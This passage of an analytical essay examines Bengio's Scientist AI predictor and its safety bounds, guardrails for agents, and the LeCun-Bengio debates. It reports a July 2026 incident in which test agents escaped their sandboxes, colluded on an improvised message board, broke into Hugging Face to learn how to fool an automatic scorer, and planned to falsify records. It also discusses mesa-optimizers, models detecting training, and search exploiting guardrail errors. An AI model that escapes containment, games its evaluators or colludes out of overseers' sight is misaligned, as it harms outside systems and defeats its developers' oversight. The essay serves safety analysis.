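Next, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with roughly the same loss, meaning the same overall distance from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialized networks. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. At every step of training,

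P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of those shares, which proves that it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at first and training raises the share a thousandfold, the bound is one in a million. If training raises it a billionfold, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if the initial share multiplied by the increase is small, and nobody can yet calculate either number.

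### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 turns in the same direction. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

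The figure's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues say it is only illustrative. A single underlying mistake can cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 wrongly classified constant reassurance as harmless, it might approve every one of those turns, and R_shell would be close to one in 1,000.

An appendix gives a geometric argument that doesn't assume errors are independent. Suppose predictors with the same loss can differ from the posterior in 10,000 directions, and 100 of these matter for the harm. If deviations are equally likely in every direction, on average 1 per cent of a predictor's squared deviation lies in the harmful directions. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 5 per cent, the appendix's formula puts the fraction of predictors that are dangerous below 10^−89. But if the training loss penalizes errors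 in the harmful directions so weakly that a 5 per cent share is typical, the argument gives no protection.

If only one in a million training questions were about harm, a predictor could get all of them badly wrong and still have a very low average loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give such questions substantial weight. Developers can arrange and check this weighting.

### Does training favour them?

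In his talk, Bengio used the game of Go to show how rarely goal-directed behaviour arises by chance. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, random play has about a 10^−200 chance of finding a winning line. Go programs find such lines because training rewards winning. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because their training contains no comparable reward for causing harm, so any concentration of dangerous predictors would have to arise by chance.

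An accidental effect can still be large. In the model that Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019, searching internally helps a network more in training as its tasks become more varied, and answering any question about the world is among the most varied tasks. If networks that search internally are more often dangerous than others with the same loss, training for accuracy alone could considerably raise the share of dangerous networks. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, also predict which networks are dangerous. A strong correlation would indicate a large C_bad.

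The table separates what the paper proves from what it assumes or supports with informal arguments.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior satisfies the symmetry rule | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if training has a finite C_bad |
| Overconfident answers become rare with more computing power | Proved, if the predictor converges to the posterior |
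| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning | Argued |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior keeps total harm within the limit | Assumed |
| Nobody has rigged the prior or the data | Assumed |

Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a weaker result. If the predictor eventually reaches the posterior, and a guardrail using the posterior is adequate, the system is safe in the limit. That result doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that developers would deploy.

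### Objections to the predictor

The most direct threat is that training turns the predictor into a mesa-optimizer, with its own learned goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that its internal search would either show up in the Explainer's statements or require a coordinated pattern of errors, which would raise the loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so its weights would have to contain the whole plan. But a network could answer every training question correctly and go wrong only on a few that come up after release. The loss in theory covers those questions too, but training can check only a sample of all possible questions.

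An experiment by LawZero makes this worry more concrete. Researchers disturbed the activations of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, which switches off some activations at random. Developers have used dropout in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. The experiment didn't show that any model behaves differently as a result, and it didn't involve Bengio's predictor.

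The predictor might also contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and Bengio says his design solves only part of it. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor may answer "unknown" even when it has the relevant information, but it won't be confidently wrong. A cautious guardrail can then block any action for which the prediction is uncertain.

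This works only if the predictor's ignorance shows up as uncertainty in its answers. Suppose a new cleaning product has a 40 per cent chance of being toxic given all the evidence, but the predictor fails to use some of what it has learned and returns the usual rate for such products, 0.1 per cent. A guardrail relying on that estimate would let the product through. Bengio proposes asking the predictor whether the posterior probability lies within a given range, a mathematical question with a definite answer. A well-trained predictor should then either answer that the probability is not below 1 per cent or report that it is uncertain. Nobody has shown that a real network would do this reliably.

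Exact posteriors are also impossible to compute for a model of the whole world. Bengio and colleagues argue that approximating them makes a predictor less accurate but gives it no incentive to influence outcomes, and that users can allow for the error with a safety margin. If the predictor's error is at most 2 percentage points and the posterior must stay below 5 per cent, users can require the predictor's estimate to be below 3 per cent. But the group leaves measuring that error to future work.

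A predictor that never acts may learn less than one that runs experiments, because observations alone often don't show which of two things causes the other. In Bengio's design, separate code can run the experiments, and developers can add the results to the dataset for a later training run. Each run still uses a fixed dataset, so training doesn't reward a predictor for influencing the next one's data.

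However, developers can reintroduce selection between runs. If a company trains ten predictors and keeps the one whose customers are happiest, it has made a best-of-10 selection on consequences, which amounts to 1.4 nats. Over twenty generations, with each predictor built from the previous winner, that could add up to 28 nats. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid letting deployment outcomes influence the choice of future predictors, but their bound covers only a single run, so it can't ensure that developers follow this rule. The rule would also be hard to follow, because it prohibits what most companies would consider ordinary quality control. Under the rule, after a guardrail misses an attack, developers can add the attack to the next dataset, but they can't keep whichever new version stops the most attacks in use.

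### No trained predictor yet

The case is still theoretical because LawZero has not published results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. A limited search found no detailed outside critique of the bound.

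A full test would be expensive because Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. They suggest that fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data could still provide evidence about whether the method improves safety and reasoning.

Their proposed test of the bound could start much smaller, with researchers training many networks to the same loss and searching for dangerous ones. Finding several would refute the claim that R_shell is small. If 1,000 independent runs produced none, researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that training produces fewer than about three dangerous predictors in 1,000, a far weaker bound than one in a billion.

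## What happens when a predictor is used to build or to check an agent

A Scientist AI predictor would only answer questions, but Bengio expects people to build agents from it and plans to do so himself. In an April 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said that an honest predictor can estimate how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and how likely it is to meet a safety goal. Asking those questions about many actions gives a policy. He admitted that his talks had focused on predictors without goals, while people were demanding agents.

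### From answers to actions

Scaffold code could turn the predictor into an agent with a short loop:

1. A language model or an ordinary program proposes actions.
2. The scaffold asks the predictor how likely each action is to succeed and how likely it is to cause harm.
3. It discards every action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a threshold τ.
4. It carries out the remaining action with the highest chance of success. If none remains, it does nothing or asks a person.

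Suppose the dish robot has to clear the table before guests arrive, and "harm" means that a dish breaks.

| Plan | Chance of a clear table | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep everything into the bin | 99% | 98% |
| Carry four dishes at a time | 95% | 4% |
| Carry two dishes at a time | 85% | 0.5% |

With τ at 5 per cent the robot carries four dishes at a time, and with τ at 1 per cent it carries two. Without a threshold, it uses the bin. In symbols, the scaffold looks for the action a that maximizes

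Q(success | x, do(a)), subject to Q(harm | x, do(a)) ≤ τ

while a planner with a hard constraint minimizes

C(f(s, a)), subject to g(f(s, a)) ≤ 0

If C is the negative of the chance of success, and g is the chance of harm minus τ, the two problems are the same. Bengio's loop is a constrained planner in which the predictor serves as both the world model and the cost function.

Instrumental subgoals therefore return as well. If blocking the kitchen door makes a clear table more likely without making a broken dish more likely, the rule in step 4 favours blocking it, however accurate the predictor's answers are. A commenter on the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues conceded that a little scaffolding might be enough to create an agent, but argued that being able to leave it out is an important difference. People can also weaken the rule by having the scaffold pick at random among the plans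 that pass. Blocking the door would then have no advantage over the other passing plans, but the robot would clear the table less often.

### What still differs from LeCun's planner

Most planners built on LeCun's ideas predict one future for each plan. If such a planner predicts that a robot will pass a person at 1.1 metres and the minimum allowed distance is 1 metre, it accepts the plan. If the prediction error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the chance of passing too close is 31 per cent, and a calibrated predictor would report that probability. But LeCun's full design also allows for several possible futures, and Bengio's calibrated predictor doesn't exist yet.

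Designers of Bengio's loop would describe harm in words instead of writing a cost function on embeddings. He told 80,000 Hours that he needs no mathematical formula for harm, because the predictor accounts for several readings of a phrase. Suppose the rule is not to throw away anything valuable, and the predictor gives a 90 per cent probability that a chipped mug isn't valuable. Throwing the mug away then has a 10 per cent chance of harm, so a threshold of 1 per cent would block the action. A cost function doesn't include this uncertainty about what the rule covers unless its designers add it.

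Someone still has to choose which harm the predictor is asked about. If the question is whether the robot will break dishes, the answer won't cover the person behind the blocked door. Asking whether people can still stop the robot would cover that case. Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This argument is less reassuring when the guardrail has to check the results of a strong search.

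The loop also differs from a planner in where it searches. A planner can follow gradients through its world model, while the loop searches in the scaffold, where ordinary code can count the candidates and stop at a limit. This count is complete only if the scaffold does all the searching, and an outside agent may compare thousands of plans internally before submitting one.

### Checking somebody else's agent

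LawZero's first intended product is a guardrail for outside AI agents. Bengio pointed out in April 2025 that rejecting a dangerous action requires a good forecast of its consequences but does not require having goals.

The guardrail in the 2026 paper withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least α compared with withholding it. With α at 0.5, it withholds an answer that raises the risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It releases one that raises the risk from 10 to 14 per cent, because the log-odds rise by only 0.38, even though this answer adds 400 times as much probability of harm. Designers would need a lower α where the background risk is high.

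Withholding an answer, which Bengio and colleagues assume is the cautious choice, may not be cautious for an agent in the middle of a task. If a car is approaching a wall, for example, somebody needs to brake, and a guardrail that only blocks steering commands can't do that. Bengio and colleagues note that agents need a conservative default action for such cases.

Small risks can also add up. If 500 releases each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add, the odds of harm grow about 150-fold, even though each release is far below α. The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole deployment. It suggests dividing that limit among the releases but leaves the method to future work.

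### The most cautious plausible theory

A predictor that averages over theories can underestimate the risk of an action when the correct theory has little weight in the average. If one of the theories is correct, using the highest risk forecast among them is safer, even without knowing which one is correct, because the correct forecast can't be higher. But a single far-fetched theory is then enough to block an action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes considering only theories that are plausible enough.

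Suppose a cleaning robot is about to use an unfamiliar product, and three theories fit the data.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The product is harmless | 90% | 0.1% |
| It irritates the skin | 8% | 5% |
| It is toxic | 2% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 1.7 per cent. For the cautious estimate, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, then takes the highest chance of harm among the theories it kept. When c is 0.1, it keeps only the first theory and the estimate is 0.1 per cent. The estimate rises to 5 per cent when c is 0.05 and to 60 per cent when c is 0.01.

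The theorem says that if

c < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is never below the true risk, for any action at any time. The data don't have to be independent, so the result covers an agent whose own actions affect what it observes. For independent data from a fixed source, the paper has a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm. Here that is the toxic one. With enough data, this rule doesn't underestimate the risk either, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough.

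Both results require exact posteriors and a list that includes the true theory with a prior above zero. The smaller that prior is, the more the guardrail blocks. For 95 per cent confidence and a prior of one in 1,000, c has to be below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of one in 10,000 can still block an action. The 2026 paper suggests a prior that favours short descriptions. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts at about 10^−301. The corresponding c would be so low that almost any alarming theory could block an action, and the guardrail would block nearly everything.

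A small c can help the guardrail prevent sensor tampering. A theory about whether harm occurs and a theory about whether the sensors record harm make the same predictions until somebody interferes with the sensors, so the data can't separate them before then. If c is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories. If the theory about whether harm occurs also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to cover the dish robot's camera.

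Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. It paid the player after each pull, but exploded and ended the game if a payment exceeded a limit, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 pulls for each setting. With a small c, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the player earned little. With c close to 1, it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding. At intermediate values of c, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

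The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound in practice, at least on a problem this small. It also shows that accuracy doesn't make a loose threshold safe. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10 per cent, because a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

### Selecting the guardrail's mistakes

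The theorem covers every possible action, so in principle it holds however hard an agent searches. But a trained network only approximates the posterior, and the search can find its mistakes. As with a guardrail inside a planner, the chance that a harmful action gets through rises with the number of candidates. If the predictor wrongly clears one harmful action in 10,000, a search over 10,000 independent harmful candidates has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that the predictor clears.

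Good calibration doesn't prevent this. Suppose an agent considers a million actions and expects the best results from the 10,000 that are harmful. The guardrail clears all the safe actions and, on average, one harmful action. Only about one in a million of the cleared actions is harmful, so a one-in-a-million estimate of harm would be well calibrated across that group. But the agent picks the cleared action it expects to work best, which is a harmful one whenever any gets through. That happens 63 per cent of the time.

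In Bengio's favour, an exact posterior with a sound prior wouldn't fail like this. It would account for everything known about an action, including how unusually promising it looks, and would assign the best-looking actions a higher risk. The danger comes from the difference between the network's estimates and the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any finitely trained predictor may still give some overconfident answers, and a strong search can lead the agent to act on them.

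The 63 per cent figure assumes that the guardrail's errors are independent. If the 10,000 candidates are small variations on one plan, the guardrail may judge them all correctly or all wrongly, in which case the chance of a mistake stays near one in 10,000. Feedback can raise that chance. 80,000 Hours quotes Bengio as saying that an agent trained by reinforcement learning with access to past rejections might learn where the guardrail errs. Its candidates would then be much more likely than random ones to get through.

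### Less search or more refusals

If the guardrail approves one harmful action in 10,000, limiting it to 100 harmful candidates keeps the chance that it approves any of them to about 1 per cent. A scaffold can limit how many candidates it proposes and how often an agent may resubmit after a rejection, but it cannot limit what the agent does internally.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a much tighter limit. It pessimistically assumes that a question-answering AI wants to escape from its closed system, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead to its release. The paper's "low-bandwidth" oracle may therefore choose only from a short list of answers that people know or strongly believe to be safe. This would suit a robot with a dozen routine actions, but it couldn't give a scientist a new idea.

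Stricter thresholds allow more search, but they also block more safe actions. Suppose the guardrail gives every action a risk score, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe actions and on 5 for harmful ones.

| Harmful actions cleared | Safe actions refused | Chance that one of 10,000 harmful candidates passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% | almost 100% |
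| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 40% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 73% | 0.01% |

A better predictor improves this trade-off. If the harmful actions were centred on 6, the guardrail could let through only one in a million of them while refusing 11 per cent of safe actions instead of 40. So a guardrail can keep up with a stronger agent if the guardrail also becomes more accurate. At LawZero's launch, Bengio called it "really important" that the guardrail be at least as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In the 2026 interview, he said the guardrail would need less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm. Both claims can be true for familiar harms. But to judge a new kind of plan, the guardrail has to predict what the plan would do, which may take as much general knowledge as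 inventing it.

Bengio also proposes that the guardrail refuse actions when the predictor is too uncertain, but a search can select actions for which the uncertainty estimate is wrong as well.

### An agent made from the predictor

The 2026 safety bound covers a single predictor whose answers pass through its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude agentic scaffolds and leave open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact. Suppose twenty delivery robots each have their own predictor, and each predictor correctly estimates that one more robot on a footbridge adds almost no risk. If each predictor assumes the other nineteen robots will stay off, all twenty may cross at once and overload the bridge.

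LawZero nevertheless intends to build an agent after it builds the guardrail. Its overview of the Scientist AI describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he would use one network for both jobs and train it on both together, so that the part that chooses actions isn't optimized too far where the guardrail is uncertain. He considers the alternative, in which an adversary gets unlimited attempts against an imperfect guardrail, "hopeless". Such an agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford alone. Bengio and colleagues also hope to use Scientist AIs as research tools for building smarter AI more safely.

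Training both parts together removes the adversary but not the errors the parts share. If the network wrongly treats a chemical as harmless, it will both overrate plans that use it and underestimate their risk. According to the 2026 paper, training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the selection on consequences that the design is meant to exclude. Developers could instead train the action-choosing part only on the predictor's estimates, much as LeCun would train a policy to copy a planner, but the agent would then inherit any errors in those estimates.

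Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that Bengio believes the agent can keep the predictor's safety guarantees, but LawZero has not published a proof. The argument for the predictor depends on the claim that few networks steer events toward a difficult outcome when nothing in training selects for it. An agent is useful because it reaches difficult outcomes, so something has to select for success. A proof would have to show that selecting for success doesn't also select for harm. Success and harm are easy to separate when a robot clears a table. But if a company asks an agent to dominate its market, many of the most effective plans may also be harmful, and the guardrail would have to reject all of them.

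## What LeCun and Bengio have said to each other, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, when he had no rival design to defend, Bengio mediated a Facebook argument between LeCun and Stuart Russell. LeCun and Tony Zador had just published an opinion piece in *Scientific American*. "Don't fear the Terminator" argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered with his example of a robot that resists being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Bengio asked LeCun to respond, summarized both sides and added some worries of his own.

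### Laws, profits and police

Besides his technical replies about the robot's objective, LeCun drew an analogy with how societies control people and corporations. In the thread preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he pointed out that parents teach children how to behave, and that laws give adults a reason not to steal things they want. Governments also apply laws to corporations, which he counted as super-intelligent entities. He admitted that laws occasionally fail to correct corporations, and considered those failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. He expected machines to be easier to govern because engineers can edit their objectives directly.

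LeCun cited Facebook, where he worked, as evidence that people do correct bad objectives. It had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that the example supported his own point. Facebook, he said, had put the wrong objective into a system that wasn't very clever but reached billions of people for hours a day. The company had been able to reset that objective, but it was itself built to maximize profit, another fixed objective, and nobody could switch that off. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because people had seen side effects and changed the incentives, as they do in business and government.

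LeCun had written that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such", and Russell asked him whether anybody had designed climate change. Fossil-fuel companies anticipated global warming five decades ago, Russell said, and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else. The law failed in this case because the companies influenced the people who would have corrected them. Laws do restrain most people and firms, so a commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* goes too far in calling LeCun's analogy with law "obviously silly". But laws work because the police and courts are usually stronger than the offender and can usually find out what happened. The analogy therefore supports LeCun well for AI systems weaker than their overseers, but very little for stronger ones.

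LeCun's answer to that problem was a second AI built only to neutralize the rogue one. He argued that it would win every time if both had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. Bengio, summarizing the debate, inferred that Russell thought such machines could make things worse, because they would carry weapons and could have flawed objectives themselves. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers and would have jurisdiction only over AI systems.

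He also suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of others, as the discriminator does in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces images and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. Bengio answered that learned discriminators tend to be biased. If developers train a generator against a discriminator that never changes, the generator ends up producing only one kind of output. This is the Goodhart effect again, and it also applies to a police AI. A stronger system can learn to get past a police AI that never changes, so the police AI's owners have to keep improving it.

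In 2019, Bengio wrote that it wasn't clear people could solve the misalignment problem for certain, but that it seemed reasonable to think they would be able to. He guessed that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell was not. That figure would be less reassuring if it applied to each system separately, because the chance that at least one of 1,000 independently built systems failed would then be 63 per cent.

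In the thread, Bengio hoped that AI systems could learn moral values instead of following hard rules, an approach that resembles the training on human approval he now criticizes. He also liked Russell's idea that an AI uncertain of an action's consequences should avoid the action if it might hurt people, and he has kept that idea in the guardrail he is trying to build.

Toward the end, LeCun said he thought everyone could accept that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He also wanted an easy way to train the minor parts of an objective through interaction, much as people educate children. He suggested that they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio replied that smarter agents can more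 easily exploit a gap in their objective and do more damage with it, which leaves people less time to react.

### Bengio changes his mind

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the question urgent for Bengio. In a later talk, he said he had realized that AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. He told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" because he did not know how to fix the problem. His timeline had changed more than his argument, since he had already raised the concern in the 2019 thread that powerful agents could exploit flawed objectives, but had added that such machines would not arrive soon.

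In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell at the Munk Debates in Toronto. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun argued that people wouldn't be stupid enough to build something they couldn't control, and that future systems would pursue objectives with guardrails built in. Bengio and Tegmark answered that nobody yet knew how to make guardrails hold for a machine smarter than its designers, and that some people would misuse such machines however well the guardrails worked.

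Mitchell argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also know what people want. That knowledge isn't enough to make a planner safe. The dish robot could predict that its owner will be upset about the plates in the bin and still throw them away if its cost function ignored the owner's reaction. Mitchell's argument is stronger for language models, which developers train to act on what they understand of a request.

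Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience sided with Bengio in supporting the motion, and 64 per cent still did afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the rules reward the side that gains votes, but a shift of three points is weak evidence of which side had the better arguments.

In a Facebook post that October, LeCun urged experts who don't believe in AI extinction threats to speak up, and Bengio argued with him in the comments. In 2019 Bengio had mostly been clarifying other people's positions, but by the time of this exchange he had called on global powers to form a group for the defence of humanity, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*.

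### The exchange after Delhi

By January 2026 Bengio was hopeful again, telling Fortune that his work at LawZero had made him very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. A month later, he and LeCun spoke at a research symposium at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Bengio compared his proposed system to the laws of physics. The system would make predictions that don't depend on their consequences and leave people to decide how to use them. LeCun closed the symposium with a talk on world models and planning within guardrails.

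Afterwards LeCun wrote in a post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, that he completely disagreed with Bengio's premise and recommended the exact opposite. He said that AI systems should have goals, and that designers should build them so that they "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them". He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but attributed this to their lack of objectives.

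Bengio answered that he opposes goals that are implicit and uncontrolled. This removes much of the apparent contradiction. LeCun had attacked the idea of a useful system with no objective at all, but Bengio's predictor has a training objective, and his planned agent would pursue tasks that people give it. In the abstract of his invited talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio also emphasizes uncontrolled goals, warning that deceptive and self-preserving behaviour has become more common as AI systems have become better at reasoning and planning.

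LeCun and Bengio both want to get rid of implicit goals. Under LeCun's proposal, a machine could pursue only its written objective, so it would have no other goals. But LeCun assumes in his post that designers can write down the whole objective. If they have to train part of it, such as a critic or a network that rates kindness, implicit goals can return.

### The July incident

That summer, they had a real case to disagree about. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face's.

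In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a week of these events. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

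According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

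### Two explanations

In his September essay, Bengio traced such behaviour to the way developers train agents. He argued that after reinforcement learning ends, a system keeps acting as if it will still receive rewards. This would explain why the agents tried so hard to satisfy a scorer in an evaluation. Bengio also expects agents with overlapping goals to cooperate, because cooperation helps each of them.

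In an interview published on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked of them and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The table compares both explanations with what the investigators found.

| Finding | LeCun: bad containment | Bengio: goal-seeking training |
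|---|---|---|
| Agents got out through flaws in shared software | Explains it | Explains why they looked for flaws |
| OpenAI's usual monitors weren't running on these tests | Explains why nobody stopped them | Doesn't address it |
| Complex cheating became more common during training | Doesn't address it | Explains it |
| Agents risked their own scores to help the group | Doesn't address it | Explains it only in part |
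| Some agents refused to take part | Doesn't address it | Doesn't address it |

LeCun is on strong ground about prevention. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. It also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors for the investigation. Even so, the monitors are roughly the police AIs that LeCun described in 2019, and they seem to work when somebody switches them on. (They are also close to Bengio's guardrail.)

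LeCun's claim about what people asked for is much weaker. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders can't compare the agents' instructions with what they did. But the available evidence goes against LeCun. OpenAI quotes one agent's reasoning that the instructions covered the test's own target and not Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. LeCun is probably right if he means only that the agents were pursuing the score they had been set, but that would be a case of strong search optimizing a misspecified objective.

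The incident also fits badly with two of LeCun's earlier statements. In 2019 he told Russell that AI systems carry out their task with no regard to the objective they were trained on, so they cannot spontaneously deviate from it. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown that current systems are helpless in the physical world. According to Brown University (2026), his reason was that they have no concept of how their actions might affect it. In software, at least, the July agents predicted the effects of their actions well enough to carry out an attack over several days. They were wrong about the scorer, which made the attack pointless but no less harmful.

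Bengio's explanation covers more of the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI's training records support it. Attempts to find hidden files and probe system settings became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training then reinforced them. But reward-seeking alone doesn't explain why agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores and help only other agents. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help peers. OpenAI believes that unauthorized collaboration began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. Both habits come from training, as Bengio would expect, but they differ from the rational goal-seeking he recommends for predicting what agents will do.

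His account also doesn't explain why the same training produced agents that refused. Some left the message board, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. Copies of the same model would therefore not have been much use as a police force.

OpenAI's report adds a cause that neither man stressed, which is optimization at inference time. The agents behind the incident mostly used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and some tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned. Part of this may come from the tasks, since an agent with an impossible task reasons longer and also has more reason to cheat. But it would also follow from the mathematics of search, since more attempts reach rarer plans. The incident doesn't test LeCun's design, because these agents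 had no explicit planner and no written guardrail cost, and it doesn't test Bengio's predictor either.

### What they still disagree about

LeCun moved a little closer to Bengio's diagnosis in Seoul on 12 October. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ, he said that attackers can talk language models out of their safety rules and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain the models completely. He expects objective-driven systems to do better because they could check safety constraints before they act, but he conceded that building them is not simple. Bengio also wants a check before each action. Neither man trusts a system whose aims are hidden in its weights or excuses the companies. Bengio wrote in September that his talk of what AI systems "seek" doesn't absolve developers, and that a different way of training could correct the problem.

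The remaining disagreement is largely about whether people will correct mistakes in time. LeCun thinks they will. Park reports that LeCun said at the Seoul event that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. LeCun also said there that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly be able to rule humanity. He expects AI to favour defenders against cyberattacks in the long run, since they usually have more resources and can share what they learn. Bengio expects misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles by which they train the most advanced models.

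The comparison with jets leaves out the problem Bengio cares about most. The July agents looked for many ways to make a test record a pass, which an aircraft engine doesn't do, even when it fails.

The same events give some support to LeCun's point about gradual progress. The first message on the improvised board dates from 12 May, and in late May an OpenAI team saw both the board and forbidden internet access. That was about six weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, enough time to stop it. But the people who handled a related security incident in early July never learned how significant those signs were, and OpenAI didn't discover its own role until 20 July. The agents were also fairly easy to investigate. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents that planned to falsify their records meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. If a later system tried to hide its actions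 from its developers, they would probably have less than six weeks of warning.
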